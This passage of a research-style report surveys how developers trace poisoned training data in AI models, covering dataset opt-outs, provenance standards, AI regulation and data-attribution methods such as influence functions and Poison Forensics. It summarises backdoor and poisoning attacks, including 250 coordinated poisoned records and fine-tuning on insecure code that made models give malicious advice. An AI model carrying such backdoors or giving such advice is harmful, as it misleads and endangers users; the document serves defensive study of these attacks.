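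*SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the first round of opt-outs brought nine requests covering 299 repositories. Of these, 161 were already excluded because they lacked a suitable license, and the project removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the data for StarCoder, a larger model, 44 people had opted out. Anyone could also report malicious code by email, and the project planned to remove it in updates every three months.

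The username check makes requests easy to process, but it only establishes who owns a repository, so someone who contributed a file to another person's project can't remove it this way. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that others may have copied the code to their own repositories, which the opt-out doesn't cover. The same would be true of malicious code. People had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms require them to switch to the latest version, but the project depends on their cooperation. The project called removing information from a trained model's weights "an open technical challenge".

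### When another model comes in between

If contributions are used to train an intermediate model, the developer usually can't trace individual records beyond it. The developer can log every record used to train that model, but any of its outputs may depend on all of those records at once.

Ratings often affect a chatbot indirectly. The developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer can log which ratings went into each reward model, which version scored each answer and which chatbot learned from the scores. These logs are enough to list every chatbot that a hostile rater might have influenced, but they don't show how much one vote changed a particular score. To remove the vote completely, the developer would have to retrain the reward model without it, then repeat the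 part of the chatbot's training that used the reward model.

When a model writes synthetic text for use as training data, the developer can store the source documents, the instructions and the model's version. The questions and answers in Xue's unlearning test were linked in this way to the Wikipedia pages. But the text may also reflect something the model learned elsewhere. In the hidden-preference attack by Draganov and colleagues, the preference wasn't visible in the finished text. A record of the instructions would have revealed it immediately, but an attacker who supplies such text won't provide one.

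Developers also build on each other's data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets for the later stages of training are older ones that have been reworded, combined or used as prompts for a stronger model. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets through their documentation, and found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One dataset had inherited 38 percent of the questions in a mathematics test from its sources, though its makers had never added the test themselves. Poisoned records could spread in the same way. The links in *Tracing the Roots* connect whole datasets, so they show where to look for a poisoned record but not which new record came from it. They also depend on what the makers chose to document.

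Dataset-level records may be enough for synthetic text made with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the result. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making such data, recommends recording which datasets the text came from and how the developer made it. A single contributor has little influence on the text, so tracing each sentence to a person would serve little purpose. But the limit weakens as the number of coordinated records grows, so it gives much less protection against 250 coordinated accounts.

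Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the developer removes a record from the teacher, it normally has to retrain the whole student, because any of the teacher's outputs may reflect that record. Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, avoid this by dividing both models into separately trained parts. Each part of the teacher teaches only one part of the student, so a log of the pairs shows which part to retrain. With 32 parts in each model, updating the student was up to 32 times faster, and its accuracy was close to that of a student taught by the whole teacher. The experiments used small image classifiers. If a chatbot is distilled from a single undivided model, developers can use the log to identify the teacher and its outputs, but not to connect a particular output to one of the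 teacher's training records.

*DebugLM* (2026) proposes storing some of the lineage in the model by training it to associate tags with different parts of its training data. A tag can point to a dataset, which might narrow a search considerably, but the developer still needs logs to find the account behind a record.

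## What supply-chain provenance standards record

Logs like these help the company that keeps them, but training data often passes through several organizations. A developer who downloads a dataset depends on the information the publisher sends with it. Standards bodies and industry groups have defined formats for that information. Some describe a dataset, some list the parts of an AI system, and others use digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered a file. Several can help an investigator find the models that used a suspect dataset, but few can connect a poisoned record to the account that contributed it, and only if the publisher has filled in optional fields.

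### Formats that can describe single records

The most general format is PROV, a vocabulary for describing the history of almost anything. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, approved it in April 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for them. Fixed relations connect the three, so the history of the paracetamol edit from the earlier example could look like this:

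- Revision 40172 *was attributed to* contributor W-20be64.
- The cleaning run of September 3 *used* revision 40172.
- Training record 5518 *was generated by* that cleaning run.
- Training record 5518 *was derived from* revision 40172.

An investigator can follow these statements from a training record back to its contributor, or from a contributor to all of their records. PROV works at any level of detail, from a single sentence to a whole dataset, but someone has to write the statements.

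In PROV, a product is derived from something used in making it only if that thing influenced the product. Moreau and Missier give the example of paint that an artist mixes but never puts on the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from it. A training log can show that a run used a certain record, but finding out whether that record influenced the finished model is a task for data attribution.

PROV also lets one agent act on behalf of another. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department, and note that it may not matter which student it was. A labeling company could likewise name only itself as the source of its workers' ratings. Its customers then couldn't separate a hostile rater's work from everyone else's. PROV also has no protection against tampering, since anyone who can edit the statements can change the recorded history.

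Of the formats made for AI data, Croissant comes closest to what an investigator needs. It is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons, and it builds on PROV. MLCommons (2026) added provenance in version 1.1, released in February, and publishers can attach it to a dataset, a file or an individual record. The new version also has machine-readable usage terms, so software can check consent and licensing automatically. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* bases these terms on ODRL, a W3C language for permissions. A publisher could use them to state that a contributor's consent has ended, but copies downloaded earlier would still carry the old terms.

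### Formats that describe whole datasets

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, developed a cross-industry specification for data provenance. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the specification's eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The fields describe the dataset as a whole. For example, the "issuer" is whoever supplied the dataset, not the thousands of people whose text it contains.

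The specification is now at OASIS, an organization that develops technical standards. In its *Call for Participation*, OASIS set the goal of tagging data "down to database, table, and column levels". A column contains one type of information from everybody, such as all the ratings, while one person's contributions are in the rows. Even column-level tags, the finest in this plan, would therefore not separate an attacker's ratings from anyone else's. OASIS published the first committee draft on May 7, 2026, and accepted public comments until June 12, according to its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

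A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists to see which products contain it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets.

SPDX gained a dataset profile with version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes its fields, which include the dataset's sources, suppliers, known biases, and methods of collection, processing, and anonymization. SPDX (2024) specifies version 3.0.1, which also covers "snippets", or portions of files. In principle, a publisher could describe every line of a dataset file as a snippet and name its supplier, but a bill of materials with billions of entries would be very hard to use. SPDX (2026) released a test version of 3.1 in January, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* had listed no final release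 by early September. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft edition of SPDX that includes the AI and dataset profiles.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. Ecma International published the second edition of the formal standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, in December 2025. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains two ways to list training data in version 1.7. A developer can describe a dataset briefly in the model's entry, which also works for "individual snippets of data", or give the dataset its own full entry with its provenance.

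One example in the guide is a medical model trained on two public datasets, each with a code for its exact version. The example mistakenly gives both datasets the same name, so readers can tell them apart only by their codes and web addresses. The codes would help an investigator a great deal, because a publisher may have added the poisoned records in one version and removed them in a later one.

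Version 2.0 of CycloneDX was due in the fall of 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. According to OWASP CycloneDX, each conclusion in a document will list who reached it, the method, the evidence and a level of confidence. A supplier can state that a flaw doesn't affect its product, and an independent auditor can disagree in the same document. The feature is meant for software flaws, but it would suit a dispute over whether a dataset is poisoned.

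### Formats that detect tampering

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops Content Credentials, best known as labels for AI-generated images. C2PA (2025) describes a credential as a set of statements about a file, a claim that connects them, and a digital signature. A hash ties the credential to the file, so any later change to the file makes the credential invalid. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (July 2026) refers to version 2.4 of the specification.

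C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to training data. A publisher can sign a single dataset file, a list of many files with a hash for each, or the portions set aside for training and testing. An image file can contain its own credential. Text datasets have no place for one, so it has to be stored in a separate file. A dataset that keeps a million conversations in one file may have only one credential for all of them.

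Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature on a credential usually comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, not the contributor. A later version describes an optional extension that lets a person prove control of a digital identity and link it to the file. An image dataset would be much easier to investigate if every contributor had done this than if only camera makers had signed the files.

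C2PA also suggests giving every training checkpoint a credential that names the previous checkpoint and the dataset used since then. These credentials would help a developer find the last checkpoint from before the model was trained on harmful data.

Three related projects protect the steps by which developers make software, and increasingly models:

- OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, reached version 1.0 in April 2025. It hashes every file belonging to a model and signs the list of hashes. The same tool can sign a dataset.
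- In-toto produces a signed record of each processing step, with hashes of the files that went in and came out. The project's owner can specify in advance which steps must take place and who may carry them out.
- SLSA sets levels of protection for such records. At the first level a record of the build exists, at the second the build service signs it, and at the third the service also prevents the people who use it from forging it. Version 1.2 came out in November 2025.

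These methods were designed for compiling software, but a developer could treat data cleaning as a build and record the input files, the version of the cleaning program, and the output files. The developer could then detect a harmful example that an intruder added between cleaning and training, but not one that a contributor submitted in the ordinary way, because that example was in the input from the start.

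### Five questions for each standard

| Standard and status | Identifies single records? | Identifies contributors? | Records transformations? | Detects tampering? | Supports withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV, W3C standard since 2013 | Yes, if someone describes each one | Yes, as agents | Yes | No | Can note a removal but has no procedure for it |
| Data & Trust Alliance specification, OASIS draft of May 2026 | No | Only the dataset's source and issuer | Yes, in outline | Not by itself | No, only usage rules for the dataset |
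| SPDX 3.0.1, with 3.1 in testing in January 2026 | Possible with snippets, but impractical at scale | Usually only suppliers | Yes, as a description | Yes, with hashes and a separate signature | No |
| CycloneDX 1.7, with 2.0 due in fall 2026 | Can describe selected examples | Usually only suppliers | Yes, as a description | Yes, with hashes and a signature | No |
| Croissant 1.1, February 2026 | Yes, optionally | Yes, optionally | Yes | Partly, with file hashes | Can state consent terms but has no procedure for removal |
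| C2PA 2.4, in use in July 2026 | Only if each record is a separate file | Usually the tool's vendor, optionally the person | Yes | Yes | No, only permission or refusal for AI training |
| OpenSSF Model Signing 1.0, April 2025 | Only if each record is a separate file | Only the signer | No | Yes | No |
| SLSA 1.2, November 2025, and in-toto | Only if each record is a separate file | Only whoever ran a step | Yes | Yes | No |

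A developer can combine these formats. A Croissant file could hold the PROV statements for each record, and a signature could protect the file against later changes. Together they would cover the first four questions but not the last, because none of the standards defines a message that a publisher could use to tell everyone who has downloaded a dataset to remove certain records.

### A signed dataset with 250 poisoned records

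Suppose a publisher collects 2 million conversations from 40,000 accounts and stores them in 200 files. An attacker controls 20 of the accounts and has used them to submit 250 poisoned records, 12 or 13 from each. That number was enough to create a simple backdoor in pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The publisher doesn't notice the poisoned records, fills in the required metadata correctly and signs the dataset. A developer verifies the signature and trains a chatbot on it.

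The signature is valid because of how it works. Let C be the clean records, P the 250 poisoned ones, H a hash function and s the publisher's private key. The publisher computes

σ = Sign(s, H(C ∪ P))

and anyone with the matching public key p can test a copy D of the dataset with

Verify(p, H(D), σ)

The test succeeds if D is exactly what the publisher signed, regardless of how its records would affect a model. The poisoned dataset therefore passes. If the developer later deletes the poisoned records, the test fails until the publisher signs the cleaned dataset, because H(C) differs from H(C ∪ P).

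C2PA's 2025 paper explains that a valid credential shows the provenance information is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not that it is true. C2PA's AI guidance is less careful. It states that once developers have trained a model with protected data and software, "it can then be used to make secure predictions", though it adds that someone could still alter the model afterwards. The quoted claim is too optimistic, because the data is protected only once someone signs it.

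The signature still helps the investigator. If the developer's copy matches the signature, nobody inserted the poison on a download site or on the developer's servers after the publisher signed the data. In-toto records could narrow down the source further. If the publisher kept one for each cleaning step, and the files it originally collected already contain the 250 poisoned records, the poison came from outside rather than from someone with access to the cleaning software.

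Next, the investigator needs to know which models are affected, and SPDX and CycloneDX are best for this. A company with 30 models can search their bills of materials for the dataset's version code, and perhaps find that it used the dataset for four of them. The OASIS metadata adds the dataset's source, dates and intended use, and a contact for the developer. Sherman recommends that organizations get to know their data suppliers and check their security practices, but the supplier in this case is honest and careful, and would probably pass such a check.

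The investigator needs provenance for each record, in PROV or in Croissant's optional fields, to trace the dataset back to the 20 accounts. Suppose a detector finds 25 of the 250 poisoned records. If the metadata only describes whole files, the developer can delete those 25 records, but the other 225 remain. If the 250 records are spread evenly over the 200 files, deleting every file that contains one of the 25 would remove about a tenth of the dataset and still leave most of the poisoned records in place.

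With a contributor identifier on each record, the developer can remove every account with a hit. Under the same assumptions as before, this catches

120 × (1 − 0.9¹²) + 130 × (1 − 0.9¹³) ≈ 183

poisoned records on average and leaves about 67, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor for Souly and colleagues. An optional metadata field could therefore decide whether retraining works.

Even with all 20 accounts identified, the investigation has dealt with only one company's copy of the dataset. Other developers have the same dataset with the same valid signature. As with The Stack, the publisher can only release a clean version and rely on them to switch to it.

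### What laws and official guidance require

The rules in force in late 2026 mostly require developers to describe their data, not to make it traceable. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025.

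The template covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, companies list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content they took, with a lower requirement for small companies. For user data, they state whether they trained on people's interactions with their AI models or other services, and name the services. An investigator could learn that a company trained on chats from a certain app, but not which chats or accounts it used. If a poisoned comment came from a small website, the company may not have to list that website's domain.

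The Act's stricter data rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires their developers to manage how they collect data, where it comes from, and how they label and clean it. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. Arguably, a company can't respond well to poisoning unless it can find the other records from the same source, so this is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring traceability, though it doesn't mention contributor identifiers.

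Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as toys.

California's law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. It covers systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and give the approximate number of data points. They must also state when they collected the data, how they cleaned or modified it, and whether it includes personal information. These disclosures, too, describe whole datasets, so a developer can comply without being able to trace individual records.

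Security agencies have gone further in non-binding advice. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. *AI Data Security* lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data over time. It advises organizations to verify data with hashes and sign each revision. It also recommends a signed provenance database in which entries can be added but not altered, partly to help identify where malicious data came from. Such a database could hold everything an investigator needs if the organization chose to record contributors in it.

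### Who uses the standards

Adoption figures are large but mostly concern uses other than tracing training data. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, but the most visible use of the standard is labeling images, audio and video. According to OWASP CycloneDX, more than 300 tools support its format. The Python Software Foundation has included SPDX lists with its official releases since version 3.14 in October 2025, but those lists cover software. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalog, which protects the files against changes but provides no information about the training data.

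Croissant has the highest reported adoption of the dataset standards. The Open Data Institute reports that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, carry Croissant metadata. Hugging Face generates much of this metadata automatically from the files, a process that can identify column names and file types but not who wrote each record. The format is therefore widely available, but publishers may not be using its new provenance fields.

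The OASIS specification is at an earlier stage. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat were among those that proposed its committee. Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, called a vote on the first draft, and six of the eight voting members approved it. All six worked for Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data, a data company. IBM helped create the original specification and tested it on its own process for clearing datasets for use, hoping to handle a growing number of requests faster. Such a test can show whether standard metadata saves time in approving data, but not whether it helps to find a hostile contributor afterwards.

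RAND lists CycloneDX's machine-learning format among the off-the-shelf options for data provenance. A company that adopts the format will know which datasets it has used, which many companies may not know now. But the company may wrongly conclude that it has also dealt with data poisoning.

### Is finer disclosure worth the cost?

Supporters of more detailed disclosure argue that people can't check a model's data if they don't know what it is. Writers and artists want to see whether a company used their work, and developers who build on a dataset want to know what they are inheriting. Supporters also expect savings, such as the lower purchasing costs and fewer duplicate datasets mentioned on the Open Source Initiative's page about the Data & Trust Alliance specification.

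Many AI companies regard their choice of training data as a trade secret. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable information to competitors. The EU made a concession to this concern in the AI Act, whose introduction calls for summaries of training data that are broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Companies can also point out that a public list of every record would expose contributors and show attackers which of their texts had passed the filters.

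Others doubt that people will use the information. Introducing an interview with Allan Friedman, a pioneer of software bills of materials, Schleifer (2026) says in *Software Transparency Is Changing* that organizations must act on what they know about the contents of their software. This is even harder for training data, because a list of components is useful when someone announces that one of them is faulty, and there is no established way to announce that a record is poisoned.

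Storage is a weaker objection than it seems. A basic entry with a hash, a contributor code, a date and a source might take 100 bytes. For the 9.8 billion web pages in the deduplicated Olmo 3 collection, that comes to

9,800,000,000 × 100 bytes ≈ 1 terabyte

which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Fuller records, such as OriginBlame's, take more. The larger costs are probably in collecting reliable identifiers, protecting them and keeping them correct through every processing step.

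Most of the dispute, though, is about what companies should publish, and removing harmful data doesn't require publishing anything. A dataset's publisher could attach a coded contributor identifier to each record and keep the key to itself. When it discovered the 20 hostile accounts, it would send their codes to every developer who had downloaded the data, and each could delete the matching records without learning anyone's name. The public summary wouldn't need to be any longer. The publisher would need a list of its customers and an agreed format for the notice. Until a standard provides that format, a developer can ask for both in the contract when it buys the data.

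## Tracing a harmful behavior back to training records

The investigations described so far began after a detector had found some poisoned records. But often a developer has only a bad output, such as the shop's chatbot recommending a fraudulent seller, and a million stored conversations that could have caused it. Data attribution can estimate which conversations caused the output, and the developer can then look up who contributed them.

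### Influence functions

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without one record, check whether the bad output becomes less likely, and repeat this for every record. With a million records, that means a million training runs. Influence functions, a statistical technique that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model, without retraining.

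Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the average error ℓ over n records. At that point the gradients of all the records cancel out. Removing record z upsets the balance, and the weights shift until the remaining gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, a table that describes how quickly the average gradient changes as each weight moves:

shift in weights ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

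Multiplying the shift by the gradient for the bad output z′ gives the change in the model's error on z′. The factor 1/n is the same for every record, so researchers usually leave it out. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the resulting score as

I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′; θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

A high score means the model would be less likely to produce the bad output if it had not been trained on z. The first term, the test gradient, describes which changes to the weights would make the bad output less likely. The last term, the training gradient, describes how z pushed the weights during training. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how strongly the other records constrain each weight.

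A model with only two weights shows why the inverse Hessian matters. Let the test gradient be (1, 1), the gradient of record A (2, 0) and that of record B (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, A's score becomes 2/4 = 0.5 and B's becomes 1/0.5 = 2. B is now four times as important as A, because the rest of the data tightly constrains the first weight and removing A would hardly move it.

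Real neural networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that training rarely stops at a true minimum, that the Hessian often has no usable inverse, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the score measures. Retraining is also partly random, so even the exact answer varies from run to run. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of language models found that the scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data. A high score is a reason to inspect a record, but weak evidence by itself.

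### Cheaper estimates

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries. That is far too many to compute or store, so every practical method simplifies the formula.

TracIn leaves the Hessian out. A training step on record z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size, so it lowers the error on the bad output by about

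η · ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints. It is simple, but in the two-weight example it would rank A above B. TRAK compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of random mixtures of its entries and corrects for curvature only in that smaller space.

Low-rank methods compress further. In one layer of a network, the gradient is a table of numbers. LoRIF first shrinks it, for example to 32 rows and 32 columns, then approximates that table as the product of two lists, u and v, with 32 numbers each. It has to store only 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Follow the Gradient*. The similarity of two records is then

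s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

summed over the layers. LoRIF also applies an approximate curvature correction. *LoRIF* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters. On the largest, LoRIF scored 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as LoGRA, an earlier compression method, in a test of how much further training on the top-ranked records strengthens an output. Retraining the model on many different subsets would be a more direct test but is infeasible at that size.

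### Similar wording and actual cause

A developer can also search the training data for the wording of the bad output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in Olmo models' training data that match parts of an answer word for word. Such a search is fast and needs no gradients, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. A search for the fraudulent seller's name would also return complaints from customers the seller had cheated. A search would return nothing useful for the hidden-preference attack by Draganov and colleagues, because the poisoned text never mentioned the subject of the preference.

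Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence functions with text matching by BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, in a test where they knew which training sentences were responsible for the model's correct answers. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then counted how many of each method's ten top-ranked sentences for each question came from the removed set.

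The best influence method scored 86 percent on sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30 percent on reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". BM25 scored 100 percent on the pronouns, probably because the matching sentences contain the same pronoun. Of the other kinds of question, BM25 was about level with the best influence method on one and worse on the rest.

Facts were harder, and no influence method scored above 35 percent. When the researchers asked a model trained on Wikipedia about facts such as the capital of France, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. The incomplete sentences may have helped, since a model learns about Paris from many texts. An investigator therefore can't clear a record just because it doesn't contain the false claim. But some rankings were misleading.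 About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as datelines. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a scaling step that gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. In a real investigation, this could cast suspicion on people who write short messages.

### Why poisoned records act as a group

Scoring records one at a time works poorly for tracing poisoning. Suppose a backdoor needs 150 poisoned records and the attacker supplied 250. Removing any one of them would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so each record's true effect is close to zero, even though together they are the whole cause.

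Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, saw this problem in practice. They used influence functions to trace a common backdoor in a small image classifier, and both precision and recall were below 69 percent. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They developed a method that looks for guilty groups by ruling out innocent ones:

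1. The investigator starts with the model, its training data and the exact input that led to the wrong answer.
2. For each training image, the software computes how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that image and gave every class the same probability. Images with similar results have similar effects on the model.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the images into two groups on this basis.
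4. For each group, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget that group and remember everything else. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, the group is innocent and the software sets it aside.
5. The software repeats the last two steps on the remaining images until it can't rule out any more. Those that are left are the responsible set.

The test in step 4 works because forgetting innocent images raises the share of poisoned ones, which usually strengthens the attack. In one experiment, the model's average error on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09, or about 91 percent confidence. Confidence rose to about 98 percent after the model forgot an innocent group and fell to 0.1 percent after it forgot a poisoned one. A difference this large makes the yes-or-no test much easier than measuring the effect of one image.

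Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware. Precision was at least 98.4 percent and recall at least 96.8 percent in every case, and a trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The records the method missed were mostly harmless. In an attack on face recognition that used eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving out the missed images lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

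The researchers also tested an attacker who disguised the poisoned images by making their effect on the weights more like that of clean images. In an attack on a face classifier, the disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 28 percent, and the trace still had a precision of about 96 percent. Apparently, an attacker can't make the poison's effect on the model look ordinary and still have the poison work.

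The method's first round can also show whether poisoning was involved. When a classifier makes an ordinary mistake, making it forget either half of the training data tends to affect the wrong answer, so the software can't rule out either half and stops. In the tests, it attributed none of the ordinary errors to poisoning.

These results may not carry over to language models. The image backdoors poisoned 10 percent of the training data, enough for a clustering algorithm to separate the poisoned examples. An attack using 250 documents among billions would make up only a tiny fraction of one of the two groups. Every round also requires fine-tuning on the full dataset, which would take an enormous amount of compute for pretraining data.

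### Repeating the test with an altered input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, made influence functions more useful against smaller attacks. They compute every record's influence on the wrong answer, then alter the input by blurring, rotating or recoloring the image and pairing it with a random label, and compute the influence again. For training record i and alteration j, the change is

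Δᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ, gⱼ(z′)) − I(zᵢ, z′)

where gⱼ(z′) is the altered input. A poisoned record teaches the model to connect a trigger with a wrong label. The alteration breaks that connection, so the record's influence falls almost every time. The influence of a clean record rises in some cases and falls in others. The method flags records whose influence falls sharply under nearly all the alterations.

Li and colleagues tried three attacks on each of two image datasets. In all six cases, the attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a model retrained without the flagged images. The next best methods achieved this in three cases. In the attack with the most hidden trigger, 125 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The method found all of them, but with a precision of only 2.9 percent, which implies that it flagged about 4,300 images. The retrained model was still almost as accurate as before,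 so the list was good enough for repairing the model. It was much less useful for finding the culprit, because it contained more than 30 clean images for every poisoned one.

Another attack, Witches' Brew, makes invisible changes to images and leaves their labels correct. On one dataset, the method found only 19.4 percent of the altered images, but removing those stopped the attack completely. When the researchers instead removed the other 80.6 percent, the attack still worked every time. A forget set with low recall can therefore be enough if it contains the records that caused the harmful behavior.

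The researchers also found that starting from a bad output works better than starting from a known poisoned record. On the same dataset, a search that started from a poisoned training image found only 8.4 percent of the other poisoned images, and the attack still worked. Starting from several bad outputs works better than starting from one. In a third dataset, with 10 percent of the images poisoned, precision rose from 49 percent with one bad output to 67 percent with ten. The shop would benefit from collecting every complaint about the fraudulent seller before starting the search.

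### Choosing a forget set from examples of bad behavior

Ranking records by influence leaves open how many to remove. In *The forget-set identification problem*, D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025) ask the developer for two sets of examples: outputs that should change, U, and outputs that should stay the same, W. If α(t, z) is the estimated impact of training record t on the model's prediction for z, and bₜ is 1 for records in the forget set and 0 for all others, the task is to

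minimize Σ bₜ · α(t, w), summed over all t and all w in W,

subject to Σ bₜ · α(t, u) ≥ T for every u in U

In words, the forget set's influence on every unwanted output must reach a threshold T, while its influence on the wanted outputs must be as small as possible. The second condition helps protect useful records that have some connection to the bad behavior. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the underlying problem, in which the developer checks each candidate set by retraining, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Using the estimates α avoids the retraining, and standard optimization software can then look for a solution.

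One test used 1,000 images from one class of CIFAR-10 as the unwanted examples. After retraining without the chosen records, predictions changed for 99.9 percent of the unwanted examples and stayed the same for 96.5 percent of the wanted ones. Removing the most influential records for each unwanted example instead changed only 34.5 percent of the unwanted predictions.

This success required a forget set of about 19,000 images, more than three times as many as the class contains, and overall accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points. Forgetting an entire class is a much broader goal than removing a backdoor, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not test poisoned data. Still, a forget set of that size would remove the work of many innocent contributors.

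### Attribution on a million fine-tuning examples

The main obstacle to using gradients on language models has been the amount of computation required. Reddy and colleagues reduced it with SimpleLoRIF, which drops LoRIF's curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. The gradients were computed with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger model would take longer.

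Researchers looked for training examples that make a model less safe without looking harmful. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 question-and-answer pairs with unsafe answers, then removed the 20 percent of the Tulu 3 dataset whose gradients were most similar. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 47.7 to 37 percent for a Qwen model, from 38 to 30 percent for a Llama model and from 48 to 41 percent for an Olmo model. Filtering the data with a language model that judged the safety of each text made little difference. When the researchers removed 40 percent of the data for the Llama model, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that they had begun to discard examples that supported safety.

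A separate experiment by Reddy and colleagues comes closer to tracing a bad behavior. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers took two models changed in this way, collected their harmful answers, and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion.

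The second result is impressive because the code has nothing visibly in common with the harmful answers. The first is only a little better than guessing. The signal depends on the model. Before the insecure fine-tuning, the same comparison gave an AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. When the altered Qwen model processed harmful answers from Mistral instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure code usually looked more suspicious than the insecure code. A developer should therefore keep the exact model that misbehaved and trace that model's own outputs.

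In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned summarization models on data in which an attacker had changed the tone, facts or portrayal of certain groups in some of the summaries. Their software selects the training examples with the highest influence, then checks their text for signs of the suspected manipulation, such as a hostile summary of a friendly article. Between 85 and 92 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Checking only the most influential examples saves work, but the developer has to know roughly what kind of manipulation to look for.

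For models that work with both images and text, *TraceGuard* describes a filter that runs before training. It looks for patterns across groups of records, such as one phrase attached to many unrelated pictures. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in 13 of 19 tests. The filter also removed data from collections that contained no poison, so a flag from a detector doesn't prove there was an attack.

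### Why an accurate detector can produce a bad list

Suppose the shop's million conversations include 250 poisoned ones, and a detector finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It catches 225 poisoned conversations and

0.01 × 999,750 ≈ 9,998

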